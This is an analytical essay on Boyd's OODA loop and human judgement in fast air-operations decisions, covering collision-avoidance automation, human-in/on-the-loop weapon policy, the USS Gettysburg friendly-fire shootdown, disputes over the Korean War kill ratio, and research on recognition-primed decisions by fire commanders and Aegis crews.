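# Human judgement and the OODA loop in air operations: what automation changes when decisions are fast

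## Which decisions in air operations are fast, and who makes them?

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people make decisions in a conflict. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it from air combat. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) describes its original use as a mental aid for fighter pilots in one-on-one fights, where the pilot who gets through the steps sooner should come to dominate the other. Armed forces and businesses have since applied the model to decisions far removed from air combat, and lately to software that carries out some of the steps itself.

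An intercept shows the loop in a simple form, though Boyd's full diagram has more paths. A fighter is on patrol when a radar controller reports an unidentified aircraft heading for a defended border, and the pilot picks it up on the fighter's own radar (observe). The pilot has to work out whether it is an airliner off its route, a friendly aircraft with a dead radio, or a bomber. That judgement draws on the aircraft's height and speed, the pilot's training, and recent events such as an attack the day before (orient). The pilot then chooses whether to fly alongside for a look, warn it off or shoot (decide), and does it (act). The pilot observes whether the other aircraft turns away or keeps coming, and the loop begins again.

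### Three settings and their clocks

Pilots make the fastest decisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about the time the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in 2014, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happened when a pilot flew a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. Auto-GCAS is software that takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up. To decide when it should activate, engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory had pilots fly at the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the engineers set the software to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for a pilot to save the aircraft unaided. Air Combat Command describes a student who blacked out under high g-forces and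 was less than four seconds from death when the software rolled the F-16 upright and climbed.

Other cockpit decisions allow more time. When two airliners are on course to pass too close, their collision-avoidance equipment first gives a traffic alert, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, so that each crew can look for the other aircraft. An instruction to climb or descend follows, 15 to 35 seconds before that point (FAA, *ACAS Safety Letter*, 2022).

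In air defence, the people deciding are on a ship or at a missile battery, and the aircraft or missile they must assess is usually coming towards them. Their time depends on its speed and on how far away the radar first detects it. An anti-ship missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second. If it comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away, the crew has about 100 seconds for everything, including the flight of their own missile. Often they have less. Fortune (2024) reported that fire from the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement, had at times left US sailors in the Red Sea "just seconds" to decide. On a warship, the decision to shoot rests with the commanding officer, who relies on a watch team in the combat information centre, the room where the radar picture is put together.

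Battle management is slower. A battle manager is an officer or enlisted controller who assigns aircraft and weapons to tasks during operations. *From Sensor to Shooter* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) gives a strike in Afghanistan as an example of fast battle management. A controller on the ground measured the position of Taliban troops with a laser, the command centre passed it to a B-52, and the bombs hit 19 minutes after the process began. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a US Air Force experiment of September 2025 in which people took roughly 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, which are plans that match aircraft, weapons, routes and timing to a task.

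Planners write the air tasking order, which assigns missions in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls targeting "deliberate" only when there is enough time to include the target in that plan. Targets that turn up later fall under dynamic targeting. Aircraft can then strike within minutes of the information arriving, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, which corrects the common belief that a request must reach the planners 72 to 96 hours ahead. An operations centre therefore runs a long planning loop with much quicker ones inside it.

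The fraction of a second before impact and the 100 seconds before a missile arrives are limits set by speed and distance, and skill cannot extend them. A machine that saves one second in a dive can therefore save the pilot. The 19 minutes in the experiment is the time people took. Whether it was too long depends on what the enemy would have done in the meantime, and on practical matters such as how long the aircraft already in the air could wait for fuel. A machine that saves 18 of those minutes may be decisive in one battle and make no difference in another.

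### Where the machine comes in, and where the person stands

Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do, following a procedure its designers fixed beforehand. Auto-GCAS, for example, compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain, and if the path would meet the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g. A machine is more autonomous the more it selects its own actions in conditions that nobody specified in advance. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* ranks weapons by how much control an operator keeps over the way they identify, track and engage a target.

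Artificial intelligence is distinct from autonomy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which an AI system produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and can learn from data and improve its own behaviour. A weapon can be highly autonomous without being able to learn. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that searched for enemy radars and attacked them.

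Much of the software in air operations advises people rather than firing weapons. A decision-support system analyses data and makes a recommendation, which a person accepts or rejects. Wood and colleagues trace such systems back to the 1970s and place them on Boyd's loop: they sort raw intelligence into a coherent picture, which helps with observing and orienting, and then generate and rank options for the decision. People and automated systems form a human-machine team when they divide a task between them and each depends on what the other produces. In a US Air Force trial in July 2025, developers watched battle management crews work unaided and then built software to help them pick the best available weapon for an identified target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations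 in under ten seconds. The crew still needed time to judge whether a recommendation was any good.

Three phrases describe a person's role in these decisions. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts "fire and forget" guided missiles in this category, because a pilot selects the aircraft to attack, even though the missile steers itself to it after launch. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. An example is an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. In its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, the U.S. Department of Defense allowed such arrangements for defending crewed bases and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks in which missiles come too fast or too many at once for people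 to approve each shot. It did not allow them for selecting humans as targets. With a human *out of* the loop, no person is involved once the system is running. Just Security's example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, choose and strike a target with no link to an operator.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are applied loosely. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The same drone can fit either term, depending on the rules for its use. Timing also makes the terms harder to apply. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular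 formation of tanks 20 minutes after reconnaissance found it, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. A person approved the target, so there is a human in the loop, but that judgement was about a situation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

Auto-GCAS has the opposite problem. Its pilot is formally on the loop, because the system gives visual and audible warnings and the pilot can switch it off. But the student was unconscious and could not have intervened.

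US policy does not require a human in the loop, Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although US officials often refer to such a rule. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites the US government's explanation that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring",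 which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop.

### What makes a decision good

A good decision in this setting is correct, workable, lawful and in time, given what the people making it could have known. Each of these qualities needs its own measure.

Identification is the easiest decision to score, at least afterwards, because the aircraft either was hostile or wasn't. In an exercise the organisers know the truth from the start, while after a real engagement investigators have to piece it together. A plan is judged on whether it would work, which means checking that the aircraft have enough fuel, carry a weapon that suits the target and arrive in the right order. In the September 2025 experiment, 48% of the human plans counted as viable and tactically valid, against 97% for the best of the machines. The reliability of these percentages depends on how the judges scored the plans,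 which Henley does not explain.

Lawfulness is harder to express as a percentage. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. A force's own rules of engagement add further limits. Reviewers consider what the commander knew and what care the commander took. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target can therefore be lawful, so lawfulness and correctness need to be scored separately.

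A decision can be fast but badly timed. Daniels argues that a side should act when its advantage over the opponent is greatest, and that it can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the opponent is doing. Acting early can also do harm in simpler cases. Before Auto-GCAS, the F-16 had six different systems to warn pilots about the ground. They often went off too soon, pilots ignored them or turned them off, and the accident rate did not change.

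Decisions can be fast and badly wrong, as they were on the night of 21 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea while the carrier's jets were returning to it. According to the timeline in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 fighters between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The crew had tagged both jets as "unknown" and mistook the first for an anti-ship missile. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

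The crew of USS Gettysburg responded quickly enough to counter Houthi missiles, but they had mistaken Navy jets for missiles, a failure of orientation in Boyd's terms. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, even though the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was failing and the sailors on watch didn't know it. The finding concerns the decision rather than the outcome, so it applies equally to the shot that hit and the one that missed. The battle watch captain did not give an order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training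 and a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that nobody aboard challenged the mistake firmly enough.

A similar incident happened in March 2026. During attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six aircrew ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

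A person on the Gettysburg wrongly decided to fire, while software in the student's F-16 made the right decision. The two cases show little about whether people or software decide better, because software with a good map can locate the ground far more reliably than anyone can identify an aircraft at night during an attack. But they do cast doubt on the common assumption that involving a person makes a decision safer, and they leave open whether it keeps decisions good when time is short.

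## What did Boyd mean by the OODA loop, and does the evidence support it?

John Boyd never wrote a book about the OODA loop. He explained it in a briefing that eventually took fourteen hours over two days, and he kept changing the slides after audiences questioned him. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, published the slides with transcripts of several of the talks. Over time, Boyd used the name for two rather different ideas. He first explained how to be quicker than an opponent, and later how people's training and experience govern what they notice and do. The best-known evidence for the loop, from the Korean War, and most of the objections to it concern the earlier idea.

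### From fast transients to orientation

Boyd began with the physics of aircraft, comparing fighters in the 1960s by their energy, which depends on height and speed. An aircraft's energy per unit of weight, in metres, is h + v²/2g, where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fighter that slows from 250 to 150 metres a second at constant height loses as much energy as it would by descending about 2,000 metres at constant speed. Energy per unit of weight changes at a rate of (thrust − drag) × v ÷ weight, and Boyd's charts compared that rate for rival aircraft at different speeds and heights. The usual lesson at the time was that a pilot should gain energy, or at least keep it.

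In 1974 the Air Force test-flew two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, to choose between them. The charts had suggested a close contest, according to Brown and Osinga, but the YF-16 did far better. Boyd attributed this to how quickly it could switch from one manoeuvre to another, which a chart of steady conditions leaves out. After retiring in 1975, he took a small contract with NASA to explain why piloted simulations didn't match mock combat in the air. Richards (2013), in *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life*, writes that Boyd coined the term "fast transient" to explain this mismatch, the YF-16's result and the earlier success of American F-86 fighters against Soviet-built MiG-15s in Korea.

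Boyd (1976), in *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat*, asked for a fighter that could "both lose energy and gain energy more quickly while outturning an adversary". Losing energy quickly helps a pilot who has an enemy close behind. If the pilot slows and turns hard enough, the attacker cannot slow in time, flies past and ends up in front of the pilot's guns. The pilot then wants to regain speed at once, because in a fight among many aircraft another enemy may already be lining up a shot.

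On the next chart Boyd applied the idea beyond aircraft. To win, he wrote, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary, or "inside our adversaries' time scales". Tempo here means how quickly one side completes decisions and actions compared with its opponent. Boyd argued that the slower side would find the faster one ambiguous and become confused. He ended with a rule for air combat and for war in general: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd and writes about him on the website Slightly East of New, admires this generalisation. But he notes in *Fast transients?* (2010) that Boyd had defined the rate of change precisely only for air combat, and that its meaning elsewhere was still an open question.

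Boyd drew on military history in "Patterns of Conflict", which covers warfare from Sun Tzu to the German blitzkrieg and modern guerrillas. He first drafted it in 1977, and by December 1986 it ran to 185 slides, according to a table from Slightly East of New (2017). The early versions of the loop had only three steps and lacked orientation, which Boyd later treated as the most important step. In an oral history interview in January 1977, he spoke of an "observation-decision-action time scale", and Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, finds the same three steps in a 1978 talk.

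In a 1989 recording, Boyd explains to officers at the Marine Corps University how a faster side is supposed to win. The slower side forms a picture of the situation and acts on it, but by then the situation has changed and the action no longer fits. Each time this happens, that side falls further behind. Boyd asked one officer to imagine his boss giving him a task, then a second when he was already 80% loaded, then a third, with his promotion at stake. In combat, with lives at stake, Boyd expected people in that position to "start coming unglued".

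In the same talk, an officer asked whether this meant acting first. Boyd said no: "I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more." His example was the guerrillas in Vietnam, who moved slowly but still had the faster tempo because the American forces were too disoriented to keep up.

In "Organic Design for Command and Control", first drafted in 1982, Boyd turned to how one's own side works. He defined orientation as the images and impressions of the world that a person forms from heredity, culture, experience and unfolding events. He called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He argued that commanders should give junior units wide freedom, because people who have trained together see a situation in similar ways and can cooperate with few orders.

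### The final diagram

Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" for nearly twenty years before he drew one. As late as 1989, he was still describing a simple sequence of four steps, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. Early in 1995 he mailed a pencil draft to Richards and asked for a computer graphic. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), Richards recalls that they argued over which arrows inside the orientation box should be solid, which should be dashed, and which way each should point. The resulting diagram, which Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates to 28 June 1995, went into Boyd's last briefing, the four-slide *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

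Boyd's drawing of the OODA loop in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* runs from left to right through observation, orientation, decision and action. Observation receives three kinds of input from the world: unfolding circumstances, outside information, and the effects of one's own earlier actions. For a pilot intercepting an unidentified aircraft, these would be the aircraft's course and speed, the radar controller's report, and how the aircraft responds as the fighter approaches. An arrow marked "feed forward" carries these inputs to orientation.

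The orientation box contains five interconnected elements. Genetic heritage covers what people are born with, which for a pilot would include eyesight and the body's reaction to fear. Cultural traditions would include an air force's doctrine and its habits of treating certain things as threats. Previous experience is everything the pilot has flown, practised and survived, and new information is what has just arrived from observation. The last element, "analyses and synthesis", means taking old ideas apart and building something new from the pieces. Boyd's favourite illustration was a snowmobile, built by combining parts of seemingly unrelated things: a skier's skis, a motorboat's engine, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tractor's treads.

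Another feed-forward arrow leads from orientation to decision, which Boyd labelled "hypothesis", and a further one leads to action, which he labelled "test". The pilot guesses that the unidentified aircraft is an airliner off its route and flies alongside to see whether its crew responds. Boyd took this idea from the philosophy of science, especially Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people test their guesses. Feedback arrows run from decision and from action back to observation, and a third represents what the action has changed in the outside world.

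The four-box version leaves out two further arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", which start at orientation and skip the decision box. One goes straight to action. On 4 April 1965 Major Vernon Kulla, a former student of Boyd's, was flying an F-105 against North Vietnamese MiG-17s. Before one of them could open fire, Kulla did a snap roll that Boyd had taught him, and the MiG overshot. Only Kulla could have said whether he weighed any alternatives first. In Boyd's scheme a well-trained pilot doesn't need to, because recognising the situation is enough to trigger the response.

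The other arrow goes from orientation back to observation. People cannot look at everything, so their existing beliefs guide where they look and what they ignore. An experienced pilot checks the patch of sky near the sun because attackers come from there, while a novice may stare at the instruments. This influence can also reinforce mistakes. A crew that expects missiles will look for signs of one and may find them in a friendly jet's radar track, as perhaps happened on USS Gettysburg.

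These two arrows change how a pilot gains time. In the four-box version, the pilot hurries through each step. In the full drawing, the pilot saves the most time by skipping the explicit decision, which is safe only if the pilot's orientation fits the situation. Developing that orientation takes years of training beforehand. Boyd spoke of *Fingerspitzengefühl*, German for "fingertip feeling", an intuitive sense of what is going on. His example was the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and he thought this sense was partly natural and partly the product of long practice.

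The model therefore has human experience at its centre. Heredity, culture and experience are all part of a person's history, and they affect how that person interprets new information. Boyd told the marines, "Machines don't fight wars. People do it and they use their minds." He had no experiments to show when fingertip feeling is right and when it only seems right, but psychological research on expert intuition provides that evidence.

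### The Korean War as evidence

Boyd did have an example that persuaded many people. In the Korean War, the F-86 Sabre apparently destroyed about ten MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, a ratio given in the final report of the US Far East Air Forces. The figure puzzled Boyd because the MiG was the better aircraft by the usual measures. It climbed and accelerated better, flew higher and could hold a tighter sustained turn. American pilots had more training, but he didn't think that could account for so large a gap.

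He found the answer in two features of the Sabre that let its pilot get through the loop sooner. Its bubble canopy sped up the first half of the loop by giving the pilot a clear view all round, and so a better basis for orientation, whereas the MiG pilot's view was restricted. Its hydraulic flight controls, "just like power steering in a car", sped up the second half, because the pilot could flip the Sabre from one turn into the opposite one while the MiG was still responding to the first. A Sabre pilot under attack could reverse direction a few times until the MiG slid out in front.

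The argument is ingenious, but the ratio it explains is almost certainly wrong. Robinson, an Australian army historian, accepted the figure in his 2021 book on Boyd but dropped it after the historian Michael Hankins corrected him. Robinson has since collected the competing estimates from Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer who questioned the figure in 1985, and from the later historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson (writing together), and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver.

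| Estimate | MiG-15s destroyed for each F-86 lost |
|---|---|
| US Far East Air Forces, final report | 10 |
| Boyd, 1977 and 1978 | about 11 |
| Kross | 4.9 up to December 1952; 20 in the last six months |
| Werrell | 8.2 overall; 13 in 1953 |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 overall; 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions; 9.1 against all other units |
| Cleaver | between 1.1 and 1.5 |

The estimates differ so widely because the numbers of kills and losses are both uncertain. Cleaver found that by 1952 the Air Force was crediting kills on gun-camera film even if nobody had seen the MiG crash, explode or lose its pilot. A Sabre that got home too damaged to fly again did not count as a combat loss. The Air Force attributed only 110 of its 224 Sabre losses to enemy action, a share that the Russian historian Igor Seidov finds suspiciously low. Dildy and Thompson prefer logistics records to pilots'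 claims because a force has to account for its missing aircraft, whatever it says publicly. Another historian, Michael Napier, rejects the 10 to 1 ratio and declines to offer a better one. He argues that a ratio of Sabres to MiGs leaves out much of the MiGs' war, because they were also fighting ten other types of aircraft, two of them bombers.

Dildy and Thompson's figures are the most useful for testing Boyd because they separate the elite MiG divisions from the ordinary units. Their three ratios imply that the two elite divisions, the 303rd and the 324th, caused about 42% of the Sabre losses but suffered about 10% of the MiG losses. The Sabre's kill ratio was therefore more than six times higher against ordinary units than against the elite ones. The Sabre had the same canopy in both cases, so something other than the view from the cockpit made most of that difference. The obvious candidate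 is the skill of the MiG pilots, which Boyd had set aside as too small a cause.

But skill was probably not the only cause. When the elite divisions left in early 1952, entire inexperienced divisions replaced them, so no veterans stayed to teach the newcomers. Later the Americans also had many more Sabres. Only the later models, the F-86E and F-86F, had fully hydraulic controls, so for part of the war many Sabre pilots flew without the feature that Boyd credited.

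Historians have found other causes that have little to do with how fast anyone made decisions. At very high speed the MiG-15 could become unstable, flip over and spin, which the Russians called *valezhka*. A 1955 study noted that Sabre pilots were credited with many kills without opening fire. American pilots also began waiting above the enemy's airfields. According to Seidov, almost half the MiGs that two Soviet divisions lost between January and August 1952 were taking off or landing. To hide their part in the war, Soviet commanders forbade their pilots to fly over the sea or near the front line, so damaged American aircraft could escape in either direction. After Stalin died in March 1953, the remaining Soviet pilots avoided combat because none of them wanted to be the last to die.

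Boyd reached Korea on 27 March 1953. He flew 29 missions, always as a wingman, and never fired his guns in combat. By then the war was at its easiest for the Americans. A year earlier, James Jabara, a leading Sabre ace, had told a British audience that the Americans were losing an average of one jet for every MiG shot down.

### Boyd's reply, and the test flights

In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, who taught at the US Army's staff college, wrote a critique that traced the loop to the Korean air war and warned that classified information might undermine the data. He sent a copy to Boyd, who wrote on it, "No – OODA loop came from work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests" of the YF-16 and YF-17.

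The documents mostly support his account. The 1976 briefing starts from the requirements of a new fighter, and in 1989 Boyd again said that the importance of fast transients had occurred to him after the YF-16 and YF-17. But Korea mattered too. Richards lists it among the puzzles that the term "fast transient" was meant to explain, and it was Boyd's leading example in the 1978 talk. Boyd quoted the ratio in public in 1977 and 1978. By the 1980s he had stopped giving a number, though he still told audiences that the loop showed why the Sabre was the better aircraft. His followers went on repeating the number for decades.

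The test flights are also narrower evidence than the war would have been. They could show that one aircraft changes manoeuvre faster than another and that this helps in a turning fight. Because no enemy pilot was fighting for his life, they could not test the claim that a faster opponent drives a person into confusion and panic. Boyd used that claim to extend a point about fighter design into a theory of war. He was not a neutral judge of the result either. Hankins, on the same website as Robinson, reports that Boyd had secretly been designing a light fighter with an engineer at General Dynamics, the YF-16's maker, and then wrote requirements that matched it almost exactly.

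Boyd relied on stories as evidence of disorientation. He told the marines about a Second World War pilot who wrote that he could almost see a German opponent's mind exploding as the fight turned against him, and that much the same had once happened to the pilot himself. Such accounts show that disorientation can happen, but not how often it does or whether speed was the cause.

### Do fighter pilots go round the loop at all?

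Even in air combat, repeated cycles of move and countermove are less common than Boyd's early model suggests. The analyst Barry Watts reviewed combat records from the Second World War onwards and found that about 80% of those shot down did not know they were under attack, or knew too late to respond. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot whose 352 victories are the most in history, estimated that 80% of his victims never noticed him before he fired.

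Hartmann had a four-step routine: see, decide, attack, break. He looked for an enemy he could surprise, went in close, fired once and left. If the enemy had already seen him, he took what he called a coffee break and waited for a better chance. Robinson contrasts this with Boyd's model, in which two pilots have to exchange enough manoeuvres for one to fall behind. If the loop is stretched to cover an ambush as well, he argues, it is no longer original. He also finds Boyd inconsistent, because Boyd advised pilots to get in, shoot and get out before another enemy could attack them, which leaves little time for an opponent's thinking to break down.

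Major Jim Storr, the British officer whose criticisms of Boyd are the most often cited, makes the same point about aces in general. He writes that their biographies show almost no sign of repeated cycles. They win in a single pass, and they stand out for their exceptional eyesight, shooting, and "largely intuitive" awareness of the situation. This counts heavily against the idea that pilots win by going round the loop faster. It fits the later diagram rather well, since an ace who sees, recognises and shoots is relying on orientation and hardly pausing to decide. Hartmann did decide, though, and often decided to wait, which a pilot with good judgement can do when nobody has seen him.

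### Speed, scale and the trouble with testing

The complaint that the loop overrates speed is a fair criticism of the version most people have learned. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in a planning document, *Joint Vision 2010*, that American forces would observe, orient, decide and act "much more quickly than our opponents". Daniels's warning about losing touch with the opponent applies to this kind of promise.

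Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who has flown the F-16, has written the fullest defence of Boyd. He answers that Boyd cared about relative tempo and thought it should vary, because an enemy can learn a steady rhythm. Speed is also useless to somebody who has misread the situation. Osinga reads Boyd as mainly concerned with adaptation, which means keeping one's own ability to adjust while taking away the opponent's. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, by Slightly East of New, separates the loop from the methods that teams use to improve a process. It treats the loop as a representation of how a person, a team or a company deals with its surroundings, so hurrying through the steps misses its purpose.

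Osinga's account of Boyd's last work is convincing, but his complaint about careless readers goes too far. Boyd never drew the simple circle of four boxes, as Osinga says, but he described it to audiences for more than a decade, and in "Patterns of Conflict" he told them to compress their own time and stretch out the enemy's. Osinga grants that Boyd often recommended speed, so readers who took his message to be "be faster" were drawing on what Boyd had said.

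Storr's other objection is about scale. He argued in 2001 that a large force makes many decisions at once at different levels, so no single loop exists, and that reasoning from aircraft design to the command of large formations is unsafe. Brown and Osinga answer the first point with a slide from "Patterns of Conflict" in which each level has its own loop, and the faster loops at lower levels have to work within the slower, larger pattern above. Air operations centres already work much like that. The second point is harder to answer. Osinga accepts that going through the loop faster than the enemy, an idea that came from the dogfight, makes sense mainly at the tactical level and is insufficient for strategy.

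In 2013, James Hasik called some of Boyd's borrowing from science argument by analogy, and even pseudoscience. Boyd often cited the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in a closed system increases, as a reason why a headquarters cut off from the world will fall into confusion. Osinga replies that eminent scientists and economists were also carrying ideas from one field to another at the time, but this does not make the inference sound. Boyd's advice to stay in contact with the outside world does not depend on the physics, because a headquarters without fresh information will make mistakes for ordinary reasons.

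The most damaging criticism, which Osinga reports and largely concedes, is that nobody can say what would prove the theory wrong. Boyd picked historical cases that suited him and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. After any battle, a believer can say that the winner had the faster loop or, if the winner was plainly slower, the better orientation. The more Osinga broadens the theory to answer the charge that it overvalues speed, the more outcomes it can explain. To test it properly, someone would have to measure tempo or orientation beforehand and then predict the result. Boyd did require predictions from other people. Before he compared the YF-16 and YF-17 simulations with the flight data, he made every team predict which aircraft would do better, and then showed them where they had been wrong.

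### What survives the kill ratio

Without a ratio of 10 to 1, the puzzle Boyd set out to solve about Korea mostly disappears. If Cleaver's estimate is close, two roughly equal aircraft fought roughly evenly, and if Dildy and Thompson's is close, the Sabre did well mainly against weaker pilots. Neither estimate gives good reason to think that a canopy and hydraulic controls brought the Americans a lopsided victory by giving them faster loops. Robinson notes that the histories of that air war by Werrell, Dildy and Thompson, Cleaver, and Napier do not use the OODA loop.

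The test flights support the engineering claim that an aircraft that can change manoeuvre quickly has an advantage in a turning fight, regardless of what happened over Korea. The claim that a faster side can break an opponent's ability to think is plausible but was never well supported. Without the Korean example, the evidence for it is little more than anecdotes and the battles Boyd selected.

The claim about orientation never depended on the ratio, because Boyd added orientation to the loop after he had worked out his explanation of Korea. The split in Dildy and Thompson's figures has complications, but it fits an explanation based on trained pilots better than one based on canopies. Still, "experienced people see more and act sooner" is an old and general idea. To make it useful in a cockpit or a combat information centre, Boyd would have had to specify which kinds of experience help,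 in which situations, and how someone can tell a sound recognition from a confident mistake, and he did not.

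## When can a pilot's or air-defence officer's intuition be trusted?

Boyd thought that people in a changing world have to "make intuitive within ourselves those many practices we need", a line that opens *Shaping and Adapting* by Tremblay (2015), a US Marine major. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein asked fire commanders how they made decisions under time pressure. His findings suggest how Boyd's implicit guidance and control might work, and so how experts can decide quickly. Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for showing how badly intuition can go wrong, to find out when experts' quick decisions are also right.

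### One option at a time

Klein and two colleagues asked the commanders about the most difficult fires they had faced. The commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two when hurried (Klein, 1993, *Naturalistic Decision Making*). A commander usually thought of one thing to do, and it was usually good enough. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It generally accounted for 80 to 90% of the decisions in these interviews, according to Klein (2008).

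The process starts when the commander recognises a situation as typical of some kind. The commander usually recalls a prototype rather than a particular past fire. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* compares this to using a toaster, which people do without first recalling a particular slice of bread. The prototype includes a typical response and a sense of which goals are realistic, which cues matter and what should happen next.

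The commander then imagines carrying out that response in this particular building. If it seems to work, the commander acts. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it can't be fixed, the commander considers the next most typical response. Events that contradict the commander's expectations suggest that the commander has misread the situation.

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes such a surprise at a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees flames in the basement and laundry chute and sends crews to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above, a sensible plan if the fire is still low. Then the crews report fire above the second floor, and smoke pours from under the roof. The commander realises that the fire has climbed the chute, calls for a second unit and switches everyone from firefighting to searching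 for people. All the occupants get out, but the building is lost.

The traditional advice for making a decision is to list many options, score each against the same criteria and pick the best. Someone who decides by recognition instead takes the first option that will do, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Both methods are useful in flying. A pilot who has to divert because of bad weather may compare airports two at a time, on runway length or on whether mechanics there can make a repair, and keep the better of each pair. Klein expects people to compare options when they must justify a choice, settle a conflict or find the best answer, and to rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short and conditions keep changing. He thinks it would be a mistake to pick a nuclear waste site by recognition, or to compare features when an engine fails as the aircraft accelerates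 for take-off.

Recognition works only if the first idea is a good one. Klein and his colleagues tested this by asking chess players of medium ability to think aloud about unfamiliar positions, and the first moves the players mentioned were far better than chance. This supports the model, but beating chance is a low standard for deciding whether to fire a missile.

### The officers on Aegis ships

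The best evidence from air defence comes from US Navy cruisers equipped with Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles so that a ship can track and engage many aircraft at once. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel using the critical decision method, in which the interviewer takes someone back through a difficult real incident and asks what they noticed and considered at each turning point. The interviews covered 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) published a journal article on this work, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*.

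Of the 183 decisions, 103 were about what was going on rather than what to do. The officers made all 103 by feature matching or story building. Feature matching means comparing a radar contact's behaviour, such as its speed, height and course, with that of known types. Story building means inventing an explanation for what the contact has done and judging whether it is plausible. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) gives the shares as 87% for feature matching and 12% for story building. When choosing an action, the officers got 95% of their options by recognition and compared several options in 5% of the decisions. Morrison and colleagues give 94% for recognition.

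Many of the decisions about action concerned steps short of shooting. Klein describes missiles that could stay activated only briefly before their batteries ran down, so a captain who readied them too early might not have them when an attack came. Crews also debated whether to send a fighter to look at an unknown aircraft, because a fighter that arrived late could be so close to the target that the ship could no longer fire.

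An incident from 1988 shows story building at work. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off in daylight and circled the end of their runway, coming closer with each circuit to an American cruiser and the unarmed flagship it was escorting. They turned on their search radars. Then the leader locked on with its missile-guidance radar, which would have justified the cruiser's captain in shooting. The captain tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack, but that story did not fit their behaviour. Harassment explained everything they did, whereas attackers would not make themselves so conspicuous or keep their radars on while flying away, especially when Iran was struggling to keep those radars in repair.

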